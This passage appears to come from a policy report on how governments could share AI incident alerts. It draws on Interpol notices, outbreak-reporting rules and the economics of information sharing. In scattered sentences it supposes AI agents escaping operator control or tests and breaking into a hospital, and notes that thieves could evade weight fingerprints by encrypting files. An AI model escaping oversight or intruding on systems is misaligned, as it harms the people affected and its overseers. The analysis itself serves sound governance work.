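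The same reasoning can be added to the formula above. If suspicion costs the company 40 even when its incident stays hidden, silence costs 120q + 40(1 − q) on average. Reporting still costs 90, so reporting is now cheaper when q is above 0.625 instead of 0.75. Customers could create this pressure on AI developers, for instance if banks restricted AI agents from any developer that never reported an incident. But they could also penalise developers that had no incidents to report.

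The paper also finds that better tests for a disease may not lead to more reporting. When tests are accurate, trading partners take a reported outbreak more seriously and cut more trade. They also worry less about countries that report nothing. Both effects make reporting more costly relative to silence. A tool that reliably traced an attack to one company's model could have a similar effect, because a report that used it would leave no doubt that the company's model was involved.

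Rumours are less likely to discourage disclosure, because a credible rumour makes trading partners wary of a country that stays silent, which narrows the difference between reporting and not reporting. For AI, independent researchers who publish signs of trouble might have the same effect, and their work would also raise q.

The 2007 version also considers audits. If a WHO audit could credibly show how likely a country was to have an outbreak, the safest countries would ask for one to escape suspicion. Trading partners would then think worse of the rest, so the next safest would ask for one too. Under some conditions this continues until only the riskiest country has not been audited. Developers that let outside evaluators inspect their systems might start the same process if customers and governments paid attention to which developers had refused.

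The model assumes that governments cannot affect how likely an outbreak is. This assumption fits AI poorly because developers can do a lot to prevent incidents. Malani and Laxminarayan acknowledge that generous help may weaken the incentive to be careful. A network that offered to clean up after every incident might therefore receive more reports partly because more incidents occurred.

### Free-riding among equals

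Concealment could happen if there were only one incident ever. Free-riding needs a group whose members can benefit from one another's alerts.

Suppose a network has 21 members, and one of them discovers an incident each round. If that member sends an alert, it loses 30 and each of the other 20 gains 5. The others gain 100 in total, so the group as a whole comes out 70 ahead. But the sender gets none of that 100, so it would do better to say nothing if there were only one round.

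Repeated rounds can change this if the members agree to permanently exclude anyone who withholds an alert. Suppose each member is equally likely to have the next incident. In each round, a member then has a 20 in 21 chance of receiving something worth 5 and a 1 in 21 chance of losing 30. On average, it gains about 4.76 and loses about 1.43, so membership is worth about 3.33 a round.

A member with an incident has to compare 30 now with 3.33 in every later round. Let d be the weight it gives the next round relative to this one. The later rounds together are worth 3.33 × d/(1 − d), which reaches 30 when d/(1 − d) is 9, or d is 0.9. If d is at least 0.9 for every member, the threat of exclusion is enough to keep them sharing.

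The weight members give to future rounds depends on how patient they are, how often incidents occur, and whether they expect the network to last. A weight of 0.9 is easy to reach if incidents happen every month. If they happen every five years, many governments would fall below it, since few politicians can count on still being in office for the next one. An AI network that shared near misses as well as disasters would have more frequent rounds, which should make sharing easier to sustain.

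Exclusion of this kind is a penalty without coercion. In *Outcasting* (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro describe it as a form of law enforcement that denies people the benefits of cooperation instead of using physical force, and trace it back to medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church. They argue that exclusion can motivate states as powerfully as force, according to their summary on Opinio Juris (*Outcasting*, 2011).

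It is less clear how exclusion fits a network that imposes no duties. Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011) questions whether the theory can cover soft law, meaning rules that governments accept without making them legally binding. If members may choose whether to report, expelling one for not reporting is awkward. A network could avoid this by sending alerts only to countries that contribute, and every country would still be free to stay out. But exclusion would also hurt the other members, because the excluded country would miss warnings about stolen models on servers in its territory, which are the warnings they most need it to act on.

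### Who notices a missing alert?

The calculation above assumes that members always find out when someone withholds an alert. If they notice only half the time, the threat is half as strong, and d has to be about 0.95 instead of 0.9.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) examines why companies would share information about cyber attacks when disclosure is costly to them. In the simplest version of its model, each company gains a fixed amount from every other company that discloses and incurs a fixed cost for disclosing. Companies that interact only once disclose nothing, but those that interact repeatedly and are patient enough can sustain almost full disclosure, even if they can judge each other's honesty only imperfectly.

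Participants need a way to compare evidence. An independent monitor might publish a rating of each company, or the companies might tell one another whom they suspect. In an example with two companies, the one that the monitor flags can expect to gain less from the arrangement in future, while the other can expect to gain more. The monitor makes mistakes, so honest companies sometimes lose out too. A secretariat could act as the monitor in an AI network, but the governments that fund it might not accept its public ratings of their honesty.

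Naghizadeh and Liu also assume that all the companies are alike. Countries are very unequal in AI.

### When one member has most of the incidents

If one member of the same 21-member network has 80 per cent of the incidents, then in an average round it has a 20 per cent chance of receiving an alert worth 5 and an 80 per cent chance of having to send one, which loses it 30. Its expected gain is 1 and its expected loss is 24, so it would be 23 better off per round outside the network. The threat of exclusion therefore gives it no reason to report, however much it cares about the future.

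With these costs and benefits, any member that expects to have more than one in seven of the incidents loses by sharing all of its own, and 80 per cent is well above that threshold.

Its silence also affects the other 20 members. Together they have only a fifth of the incidents, so each now gains about 0.95 a round from the others' alerts and loses 0.3 by sharing its own. With a net gain of just 0.65 a round, sharing is worthwhile only if they value the next round at least about 0.98 times as much as this one. A network that loses its largest source of alerts may therefore lose some of the smaller ones too.

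If only a few countries build frontier models (the most capable available), their governments would have most of the reports about stolen weights and escaped agents, and would receive few in return. The countries that most want these warnings would have little to offer in exchange. If nearly all the relevant developers were American, for example, a threat to stop sharing reports on these subjects would put little pressure on the United States.

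A member like this would probably share selectively instead of leaving. If it sent alerts about half of its incidents, they would make up about two thirds of what each of the others received, so the others would have good reason to tolerate the missing half. *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (Opinio Juris, 2011) discusses Hathaway and Shapiro's observation that countries that contribute a lot to an arrangement are less likely to be excluded from it, and adds that such countries also tend to be powerful in other ways.

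The imbalance varies by type of incident. The people who spotted the Russian influence campaigns, such as journalists and intelligence services, work in many countries. Exclusion might therefore encourage sharing information about influence campaigns but not about stolen weights.

Recipients could also compensate the large member for sharing. Each alert is worth 100 to them altogether and costs the sender 30, so if each of the 20 recipients paid 1.5 per alert, the sender would cover its costs and the recipients would keep most of the benefit. Governments are unlikely to pay one another for alerts in cash, but they could promise fast help instead, such as freezing a foreign server within the hour. This would raise A for a country whose company had lost its model weights. The help would have to be worth a lot to a country that already has most of the world's AI expertise.

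### Relying on other members' security work

Members can also free-ride by spending less on their own security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) considers two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of what they learn to share. Each wants to minimise its spending plus its expected losses from break-ins.

In their model, a company spends less when the information it receives can replace work it would otherwise have paid for. In the simplest case, that information is a perfect substitute for the company's own spending. Suppose two identical companies would each spend 10 alone, and each passes on half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and is exactly as secure as before, because the other's information makes up the missing 3.3.

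In other cases security may get better or worse. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which sharing leads a company to cut its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk of a break-in rises by about 4 per cent. The company is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose. But people outside the network who depend on the company's security, such as patients whose records it holds, might not be better off.

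In a model by Gordon and colleagues, two companies would both gain if an organisation could enforce the sharing of security information at no cost. If they choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though the model leaves out embarrassment and lost sales, so sharing does the sender no direct harm. When one company shares more, the other spends less on security and then has less useful information to share in return. Gordon and colleagues propose charging each company for the other's actual losses and giving it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would have caused by behaving ideally. To set the charges, the organisation would need to know how vulnerable each company was and what every break-in cost. Most governments would not tell a secretariat that much about their AI developers.

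Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They also model two companies, but these sell competing products, and customers buy more when they trust the companies' security. Sharing carries a risk of leaks. In January 2003 one security firm accused CERT, a US government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing its findings to third parties, and the firm later cut ties with CERT. But if sharing attracts enough customers, then when one company shares more, the other also shares more and spends more on security. The benefits are greater in competitive markets and for larger companies.

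For the largest AI developers, this suggests the opposite of the 80 per cent example. Which is more accurate depends on whether customers notice that a developer reports incidents, and they can't reward it for a confidential alert they never hear about. A network could publish the names of regular contributors without revealing what they sent, although some customers might assume that developers who report often have more accidents.

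An alert that describes a new attack saves its recipients the cost of discovering it, so a small country might decide not to build its own monitoring team. The alert may also lead recipients to spend more on repairs. The network would benefit from those repairs, but it would have one fewer team that might detect the next incident.

Compulsory reporting would not remove these problems. Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015) presents another economic model, in which companies required to share information with the authorities spend too much on detecting break-ins and too little on preventing them. Naghizadeh and Liu, summarising related work by Laube and Böhme, note that audits and sanctions benefit society only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs. A government that requires developers to report incidents would therefore still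 need to protect those that do.

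## What do police alerts achieve without the power to compel?

Interpol's members rarely have a reason to withhold alerts, because a government that asks for a wanted notice gets help from police forces all over the world. They send alerts readily, and Interpol's worst problem is alerts that governments should never have sent. By contrast, a company whose AI agents have broken into a hospital risks lawsuits if it reports the break-in. Interpol's record is therefore a good guide to AI incidents in which the sender is the victim, such as model theft, but a poor guide to those in which the sender is at fault.

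### How a notice reaches 196 countries

Suppose a Brazilian court issues a warrant for a fraudster who has fled abroad. Brazil's National Central Bureau, the police office that deals with Interpol, asks Interpol's General Secretariat for a red notice. A task force of lawyers, police officers and operational specialists checks the request against Interpol's constitution and data rules. If the request passes, the secretariat publishes the notice on a secure website for police in all 196 member countries. According to Interpol's *Rapport annuel de 2024*, 223,641 notices were in force that year, and only 17,612 of them were public.

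Each country decides what legal force to give a red notice. According to Interpol's *International Notices system* (2025), many members treat one as a valid request for provisional arrest, which means holding a suspect while the other country prepares its case for extradition. Several extradition treaties, including the main European one, also name Interpol as an official channel for such requests. A red notice binds nobody, but it starts from a court order, and the receiving country's laws often already allow the police to act on it. An AI alert would have no such laws behind it until governments passed them.

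A bureau can also send a diffusion, a similar message that goes directly to the countries it chooses. The task force also checks diffusions about wanted people, according to Interpol's *About Notices*. Choosing the recipients would be useful for AI incidents. A developer that has traced its stolen model weights to a server in one country has little reason to tell every other government about the theft.

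Interpol sorts its notices by colour. Some colours are for missing people or unidentified bodies, but four are relevant to AI.

| Notice | Purpose | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | To find and arrest a wanted person | 15,548 |
| Orange | To warn of an event, person, object or process that seriously and imminently threatens public safety | 43 |
| Purple | To share or request information about criminal methods, devices and hiding places | 68 |
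| Silver | To trace criminal assets | None (the pilot began in January 2025) |

In principle, an orange notice could cover an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control, since the agent might count as a dangerous "process". A purple notice suits a new kind of AI-assisted fraud. According to Mondaq's *What are the types of Interpol notices*, a country that requests one as a warning must describe the method in detail and aim to prevent repeat offences.

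The history of the silver notice shows that voluntary schemes can be slow to build. Interpol's General Assembly, where all the members meet, passed a resolution on a silver pilot in 2015, according to a later Interpol resolution (2025). The pilot began ten years later. Members voted unanimously on 30 November 2026 to make the notice permanent, according to ABC News' *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (2026). The process took this long even though no country had to give up any power and Interpol already had the network, the staff and the rules.

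### Many requests, few warnings

Members are using the system more. According to Grossman Young's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions*, Interpol published 19,568 red notices in 2025, almost 26 per cent more than in 2024. It published 27,525 notices of all types, up from 18,632 in 2015. Grossman Young infers that members must find the system valuable.

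Member countries seem to value Interpol's notices mainly as a way to ask for help. Interpol published 165 purple notices in 2017 but 68 in 2024, and in 2024 the orange and purple notices used for warnings together made up fewer than one in 200 notices. A country that requests a red notice may get a fugitive back, but one that tells others about a smuggler's trick gets little in return, so members are tempted to benefit from others' warnings without sharing their own. An AI network would consist largely of warnings, the part of Interpol's system that members use least.

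Countries also differ greatly in how many notices they request. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but Interpol issued only 208 notices at its request in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the total. That was up from 73 in 2020, an increase that Daily Excelsior's *CBI-backed Interpol Red Notices doubled since 2023 with India's diplomatic, tech push* (2025) attributes to diplomacy and better technology. Ten months into the silver pilot, 39 countries had requested a silver notice or diffusion, according to Interpol's *Together Against Crime*.

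Checking Interpol's lists takes much less effort than adding to them. In 2024 police and border officers searched its databases 8.1 billion times and got an answer in half a second on average. These totals do not show which countries searched, but a project in the Pacific suggests why some search so little. Interpol created 161 user accounts for officers in 11 countries and ran nine mentoring programmes. Searches from the region then rose by 63.5 per cent in a year. The officers had probably lacked logins and training, which a threat of exclusion would not have provided.

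A notice also works only if police act on it. In 2024, police from 16 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe searched for 150 dangerous fugitives, all already the subject of red notices. They arrested 58 and located another 28. Police already knew from the notices whom to look for, but many of these people were still free until police forces assigned officers to a joint search.

### Stolen passports and stolen weights

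The closest police parallel to an alert about stolen model weights is Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents. A country that learns of a missing passport enters its number. If someone later presents that passport at a border post connected to the database, the computer finds the match, and the officer can hold the traveller while checking with the issuing country.

In 2024 the database held 133 million records. Members searched it almost 4 billion times and got 272,306 matches, or about one for every 14,600 searches. That rate is acceptable when searches are automated, but it would not be if each one took an officer ten minutes.

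One early match helped end a four-year manhunt. Ante Gotovina, a former Croatian general then wanted on war crimes charges, checked into a hotel in the Canary Islands in December 2005 with a fake Croatian passport. The passport showed up in the database, according to the Belfer Center's *Protect and serve world*.

The database works because a passport is a single object with a number printed in it, and its holder has to hand it to an official to use it. A thief who has stolen a model's weights can make a thousand copies and never show one to an official. The developer could circulate a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. But the code changes if even one number in the file does, and further training may change billions of numbers. The developer also cannot cancel a copied model, whereas a government can cancel and replace a stolen passport, making the old one nearly useless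 at any border that checks.

Fingerprints of stolen model files might still catch careless thieves. Websites that host models could check each upload against a shared list of fingerprints in well under a second, which would make them the closest equivalent to a border post. Companies that rent out servers could run the same check, but a thief could get past it by encrypting the files. Shared lists are better suited to access keys and user accounts, because these have fixed identifiers that an intruder has to present to get in.

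Stolen money is a more useful comparison when time is short, because a hosting company that holds the only copy of stolen model weights is in much the same position as a bank holding stolen money. Interpol runs a stop-payment service that police use to ask another country to block a transfer before the thief can withdraw the money. In 2024 the service helped Singapore recover more than $40 million after fraudulent emails led a commodities company to pay a fake supplier with a bank account in Timor-Leste.

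### What are the checks worth?

*An Evaluation of Interpol's Cooperative-Based Counterterrorism Linkages* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2011) estimates the benefits of Interpol's work against terrorism. It uses data on arrests and on members' use of Interpol's services to compare what happened with 12 scenarios of what might have happened otherwise. On average, the estimated benefits were about 200 times the costs.

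The study needs these scenarios because nobody can observe what the arrested suspects would have done if they had remained free, or how many of them national police would have caught without help. An average of 12 scenarios can also hide a wide range. If eleven gave a ratio of 100 and the twelfth gave 1,300, the average would still be 200. National police make the arrests, so any calculation that left out their costs would overstate the return on Interpol's work. Still, the ratio is high enough that the return would be large even if the estimate were far off. If Interpol were responsible for only a tenth of the estimated benefit, each dollar would return $20.

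Sandler and colleagues' figure is for Interpol's coordination of counterterrorism, not for connecting border posts. Gardeazabal and Sandler studied the effect of those connections in *INTERPOL's surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism*. Since 2005 Interpol has offered members two systems, one mobile and one fixed, that let border officers check every traveller against its lists of terrorists, fugitives and stolen documents. Gardeazabal and Sandler estimated statistically how many transnational terrorist attacks the countries that adopted these systems would have had without them, and found that the actual number was lower.

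The effect of the systems is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to adopt them. A government that connects its border posts may also be hiring more guards and sharing more intelligence at the same time, and the estimated effect of the database could include the effects of those changes. Some terrorists may also have moved to countries with weaker checks, in which case the world gained less than the adopters did.

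Countries without the systems could already consult the same databases through their national bureaus, so if the finding holds, the extra benefit came from showing officers the list at the moment they had to decide. An AI network might therefore achieve more by feeding stolen keys and suspicious accounts directly into companies' security software than by emailing them to a ministry.

### Notices against dissidents

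A red notice lets one government use another's police, and some governments have used it to pursue their critics. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation to take on political, military, religious or racial matters. Article 2 requires it to work within national laws and in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Interpol can refuse to publish a notice, although it cannot make a member act on one.

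Interpol tightened its checks in 2016. It set up the task force, and its members agreed to make the decisions of an independent review body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, binding on the secretariat. The commission hears from people who want to see, correct or delete what Interpol holds on them. In 2024 members approved new guidance on Articles 2 and 3, which Interpol says makes its reviews more transparent and consistent. More changes may follow, since Interpol's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) invites outside groups to comment on a review of the commission's statute. In December 2026 the General Assembly endorsed revised quality standards for national bureaus, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026).

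The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions in 2024, 54 per cent more than in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor, a blog about misuse of the system. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes 194 of these decisions to Article 3, 111 to Article 2 and the remaining 2,157 to other grounds. Politics was therefore the official reason in fewer than one case in twelve, although some politically motivated requests may have failed on other grounds first.

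The review commission's workload has also grown. Estlund Law's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* reports a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, compared with 975 in 2017. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026), summarizing a BBC investigation, reports that the commission removed at least 322 notices in 2024 because it found them unjustified.

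Critics say the reviewers cannot keep up. Freedom House, a US group that monitors political rights, found that the task force has 45 staff, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*. If they handled only the red notices that Interpol published in 2025, each would have had to review about 435, or nearly two every working day. They also review diffusions and the requests they reject. Freedom House documented 11 cases in 2025 in which governments used red notices or diffusions for repression, and named Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan. Red Notice Monitor considers this a serious undercount, because many people learn of a notice only when a border officer stops them.

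The most detailed evidence, internal files obtained by the BBC, shows that Interpol kept approving about 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks following the invasion of Ukraine. About half of the challenges brought by the people named in these notices succeeded. Red Notice Monitor, whose writers include barristers who bring such challenges, treats the gap between approvals and later removals as the best available measure of the system's errors. This doesn't mean that half of all Russian notices were improper. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, which raises the removal rate, while those who never learn of their notice cannot complain at all.

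According to JURIST, the BBC also reported that Interpol quietly dropped some of its extra measures against Russia in 2025, and that some countries now trace people through Interpol's messaging system, which leaves those people with no formal notice to challenge. Stricter checks on one channel can push abuse into another. An AI network that vetted its formal alerts but not messages between members would have the same weakness.

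In some cases a national authority has corrected Interpol's mistake. In March 2025 Kenyan police detained Yassir Arman, a Sudanese opposition politician, at Nairobi airport because of a red notice that Sudan had requested. The authorities recognised within a day that the notice was political and released him. If red notices had been binding, Kenya might have had to keep him in custody. Non-binding alerts would have the same advantage for AI. A government might accuse a foreign competitor of illicit distillation in the hope that cloud companies would close its accounts. Recipients of such an alert should be free to ask for evidence before acting.

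A bad alert is hard to withdraw from everyone who has received it. Aysoltan Niyazova, a member of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot, successfully challenged a Turkmen notice in Croatia in 2022. Police on the border between Poland and Lithuania detained her in September 2025 because of what was apparently the same notice. Interpol invalidated it in February 2026, 24 years after first issuing it. An AI incident network that wrongly named a company or an account would need a way to tell every recipient to delete the alert and to confirm that they had.

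Governments also argue over which requests are political. In August 2026 Türkiye asked for a red notice against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Britain has reportedly asked Interpol to reject any Argentine requests to arrest people involved in an oil project off the Falkland Islands (Sanguinetti, 2026, *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*). An AI secretariat could face similar pressure to issue or block alerts. It could not simply copy Article 3, because a strict ban on political and military matters might prevent it from sending warnings about state-sponsored spying, such as the campaign that used Claude Code in 2025.

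### Do warnings change what police do?

There is little evidence that orange and purple notices change police conduct. Interpol's annual report for 2024 links red notices to specific arrests, including the arrest in Dubai of Sean McGovern, Ireland's most wanted criminal. It mentions no arrest, seizure or change of practice that followed an orange or purple notice.

During an operation against online fraud in 2023, Interpol sent members two purple notices, one about scams involving digital collectibles and the other about fraudsters' use of AI and deepfakes. Interpol (2024) listed the notices among the operation's outcomes, alongside about 3,500 arrests and $300 million in seized assets. But publishing a notice only relays a warning. To show that the notices worked, Interpol would need to know whether any police force then changed how it trained officers or warned banks.

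Some of them may have done so without telling Interpol, so the lack of evidence may mean only that nobody has looked. An AI network that relied mostly on warnings would also struggle to show its members that it was worth paying for.

Silver notices are easier to assess because each one is a request for information. *銀色通告助偵查跨國不法資產* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, reports that members sent more than 300 silver notices and diffusions during the pilot and received about 4,000 replies, or roughly 13 per request. No country had to reply, and many that did were not formally part of the pilot, according to Interpol's *Silver Notice*. This is encouraging evidence that police will help one another without a legal duty.

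The replies led to more than $55 million in traced or identified assets, about 2 per cent of the $2.5 billion the requests concerned. Tracing a bank account is also easier than seizing the money in it, which usually requires a court in the other country.

Before publishing a silver notice, reviewers check that it contains enough information for other countries to act on, according to Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL releases four approved resolutions*. An AI network could adopt the same test. It could also include a specific question in every alert, such as whether the recipient has seen any of the listed accounts in the past month, so that even a "no" would show that someone had checked.

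For ordinary crime committed with AI, governments may not need a new network. Interpol already has secure communications, a 24-hour command centre and a notice for criminal methods, and Interpol (2026) announced in December that its members had adopted a resolution on the use of AI in cybercrime and terrorism. Interpol's bureaus are less suited to handling a report that an AI agent has escaped from a test. There may be no suspect or warrant, and the people who most need the report work in AI companies, not police forces.

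## Do governments report outbreaks promptly when reporting hurts them?

A government that has just found cholera in a beach resort usually doesn't want other countries' attention, unlike one that asks Interpol for a red notice. Reporting the outbreak may bring vaccines and specialists, but it may also drive away tourists and close foreign markets to the country's exports. A government whose leading AI company had lost control of a model would face a similar choice.

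For outbreaks, the International Health Regulations make reporting a legal duty, but one without a penalty.

### What governments must report

Before 2007 the regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Some failed to report even those because they feared losing trade and visitors. WHO's members agreed on a broader version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. It covers any health event that could become an international emergency, including chemical and radiation accidents.

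Governments must always report four diseases, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and human flu of a new subtype. For other events, officials work through four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
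4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a large city would probably qualify before anyone knew the cause. Because of the fourth question, a country has a stronger duty to report an outbreak when it is likely to lose a lot of trade by doing so.

According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a government has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO. It also has 24 hours to report a serious risk it finds outside its territory, so a country that treats an infected traveller may have to report an outbreak that the traveller's government has not reported.

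WHO can use news stories, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to report an outbreak. It can ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government then has 24 hours to respond. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

These deadlines apply to national governments, and the 24 hours for notifying WHO start only once officials have assessed the event. According to the same paper, the speed of reporting is likely to depend more on local and regional offices than on the national government's notification. A deadline that starts only after assessment would likewise not have hurried OpenAI in May 2026, before it understood what its agents were doing.

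### The 2025 amendments

Governments revised the regulations again after COVID-19, and the amendments took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025. They created a "pandemic emergency" category for the most serious crises but gave WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. It says the amendments help countries cooperate on fair and timely access to vaccines, treatments and tests. The amended text published by the Council of the EU keeps the 24-hour duty to notify. Governments therefore offered more help to countries in trouble but still set no penalty for failing to report.

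Amendments to the regulations bind every country that does not opt out in time. According to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament, governments had ten months to reject some or all of the changes, and Britain accepted them all. The United States rejected them in July 2025, as ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025) reports, and so did Italy. The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

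A legal duty therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will stay in the system.

### Faster discovery, but not clearly faster disclosure

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured delays in 347 outbreaks that WHO had listed in its public bulletin. For each outbreak, the researchers estimated when the first patient fell ill or sought care, when someone recognised the outbreak, and when anyone first told the public. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. WHO's confirmation took a median of 49 days. Discovery took 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific.

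The researchers then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the new regulations took effect. Undiscovered outbreaks came to light at a rate 84 per cent higher after that date. Public communication also became slightly faster, but that change could have been due to chance.

Even the faster discovery may have little to do with the legal duty. When Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after other dates, they found the largest improvement around June 2005, two years before the duty applied. By then governments had been through SARS, and websites that collect news of outbreaks had become common. Some countries may also have started preparing for the regulations early.

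Very long delays did become rarer. The number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from an average of 2.4 a year before the change to 0.75 a year afterwards.

The study could not count outbreaks that governments hid successfully, because these would never have appeared in WHO's bulletin. The 32 days also do not measure how long governments took to speak, because the first public communication could come from a journalist or a doctor.

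*Concealing Disease* tries to separate governments that cannot report outbreaks from those that do not want to. Using data on the timeliness of reports from 1996 to 2014, it finds that both inability and unwillingness cause delay. Better laboratories would therefore not be enough to ensure prompt reporting, and neither would better AI monitoring tools if the companies or governments using them still expected to suffer for what they reported.

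### The 7-1-7 target

Health officials increasingly use the 7-1-7 target as a standard for speed. Under this target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify a health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early responses within 7 days of notification. These responses include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

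*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Thailand later applied it to all 1,435 events that met its national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

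| Target | Five countries (41 events) | Thailand (1,435 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notify within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Respond within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Meet all three | 27% | 50% |

The median notification delay in the five countries was less than a day. Notification here means only that someone told a health authority responsible for acting, which could be a district office. The pilots therefore do not test whether governments tell WHO or one another. The five governments also chose which events to include, partly based on which had data, so the results may not be typical.

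The pilots are more useful for finding where delays begin. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect an outbreak. Delays in notification arose most often in district, state and provincial offices. The countries met all three targets in 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, but in none of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, perhaps because staff react faster to diseases that frighten them.

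In Thailand, about 3 per cent of the events happened in hotels, and none of those met the full target. Hotel managers may have wanted to protect their business, but guests may also have gone home before they fell ill.

Adopting the target also improved record-keeping. In South Sudan, officials had the necessary dates for only 9 of 25 outbreaks before adoption but for all 9 after it, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Of the 18 outbreaks with usable dates, 44 per cent met all three parts of the target. An AI network could ask members to record the same three dates for every incident, which would take little effort and would show whether the developer, the government or the recipients had caused the delay.

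### Why officials keep quiet

Outbreak reports can stop long before they reach a minister. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the ground, and interviewed 16 of them. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting. But 24 said the same of fear of punishment or blame, 22 of pressure not to report, and 20 of fear of economic damage.

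One interviewee had investigated cholera in a municipality that would not officially declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another described a province that blocked a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because a new disease would reflect badly on the head of the hospital. A third said officials confirmed and responded to an outbreak before writing to WHO a week or two later, although the regulations allow them only 24 hours after assessment.

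Only 11 respondents thought that punishing people who failed to report would have a high impact, compared with 40 who thought training would. The respondents were volunteers, so their answers may not represent the profession. Where staff already fear blame for the outbreak itself, the threat of punishment for not reporting may only add to their fear. An engineer at an AI company who notices that a test has gone wrong could be in the same position, and a treaty between governments would not change how the engineer's manager responds.

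### China's reports in 2003 and 2020

On 11 February 2003 China's health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths from the disease now called SARS to WHO. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report. Later in February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected residents and international travellers there. The disease reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

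China did not break the reporting rules in force when SARS emerged, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The episode persuaded governments to widen the duty to report, so the next new coronavirus was a test of the wider duty.

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019. On 30 December, internal notices from Wuhan's health authorities leaked online, and the next day the city published a bulletin on its website, where WHO's China office found it. WHO asked the national authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

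WHO had therefore learned of this outbreak within about a month, much sooner than with SARS. But China's omissions did as much damage as the initial delay. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but nobody published it until 11 January. Officials said they had no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and did not confirm that it did until 20 January. Talwar and colleagues write that local delays in reporting the outbreak and its extent set the global response back by several weeks.

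A government can meet a reporting duty on time with a message that contains almost nothing useful. An AI developer could likewise report "unusual agent activity" within a day without mentioning that the agents had reached the internet. Rules about what triggers a report and when it is due matter less if nobody has agreed what the report must contain.

### Reports from outside government

In both cases, people outside the national government gave the first warning. Early in 2003, residents of Guangdong province sent one another millions of phone and internet messages about SARS. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these messages and private reporting systems prompted WHO to question China, which then acknowledged the outbreak.

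ProMED, the best known of the private systems, is an online service whose expert moderators collect and check reports from local observers, the media and officials. In December 2019 it circulated the leaked Wuhan notices within a day. Canada's public health agency runs a network that searches news articles in nine languages, and HealthMap, a largely automated service, covers fifteen languages.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) traced the first public reports of 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Non-governmental sources were first in 39 per cent of them. The median delay was 23 days when they were first and 33 days when governments were, but there were too few outbreaks to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Governments became significantly faster over the period. *Is the reporting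 timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013) also found that WHO's reports on two kinds of flu came closer behind ProMED's after the 2005 revision.

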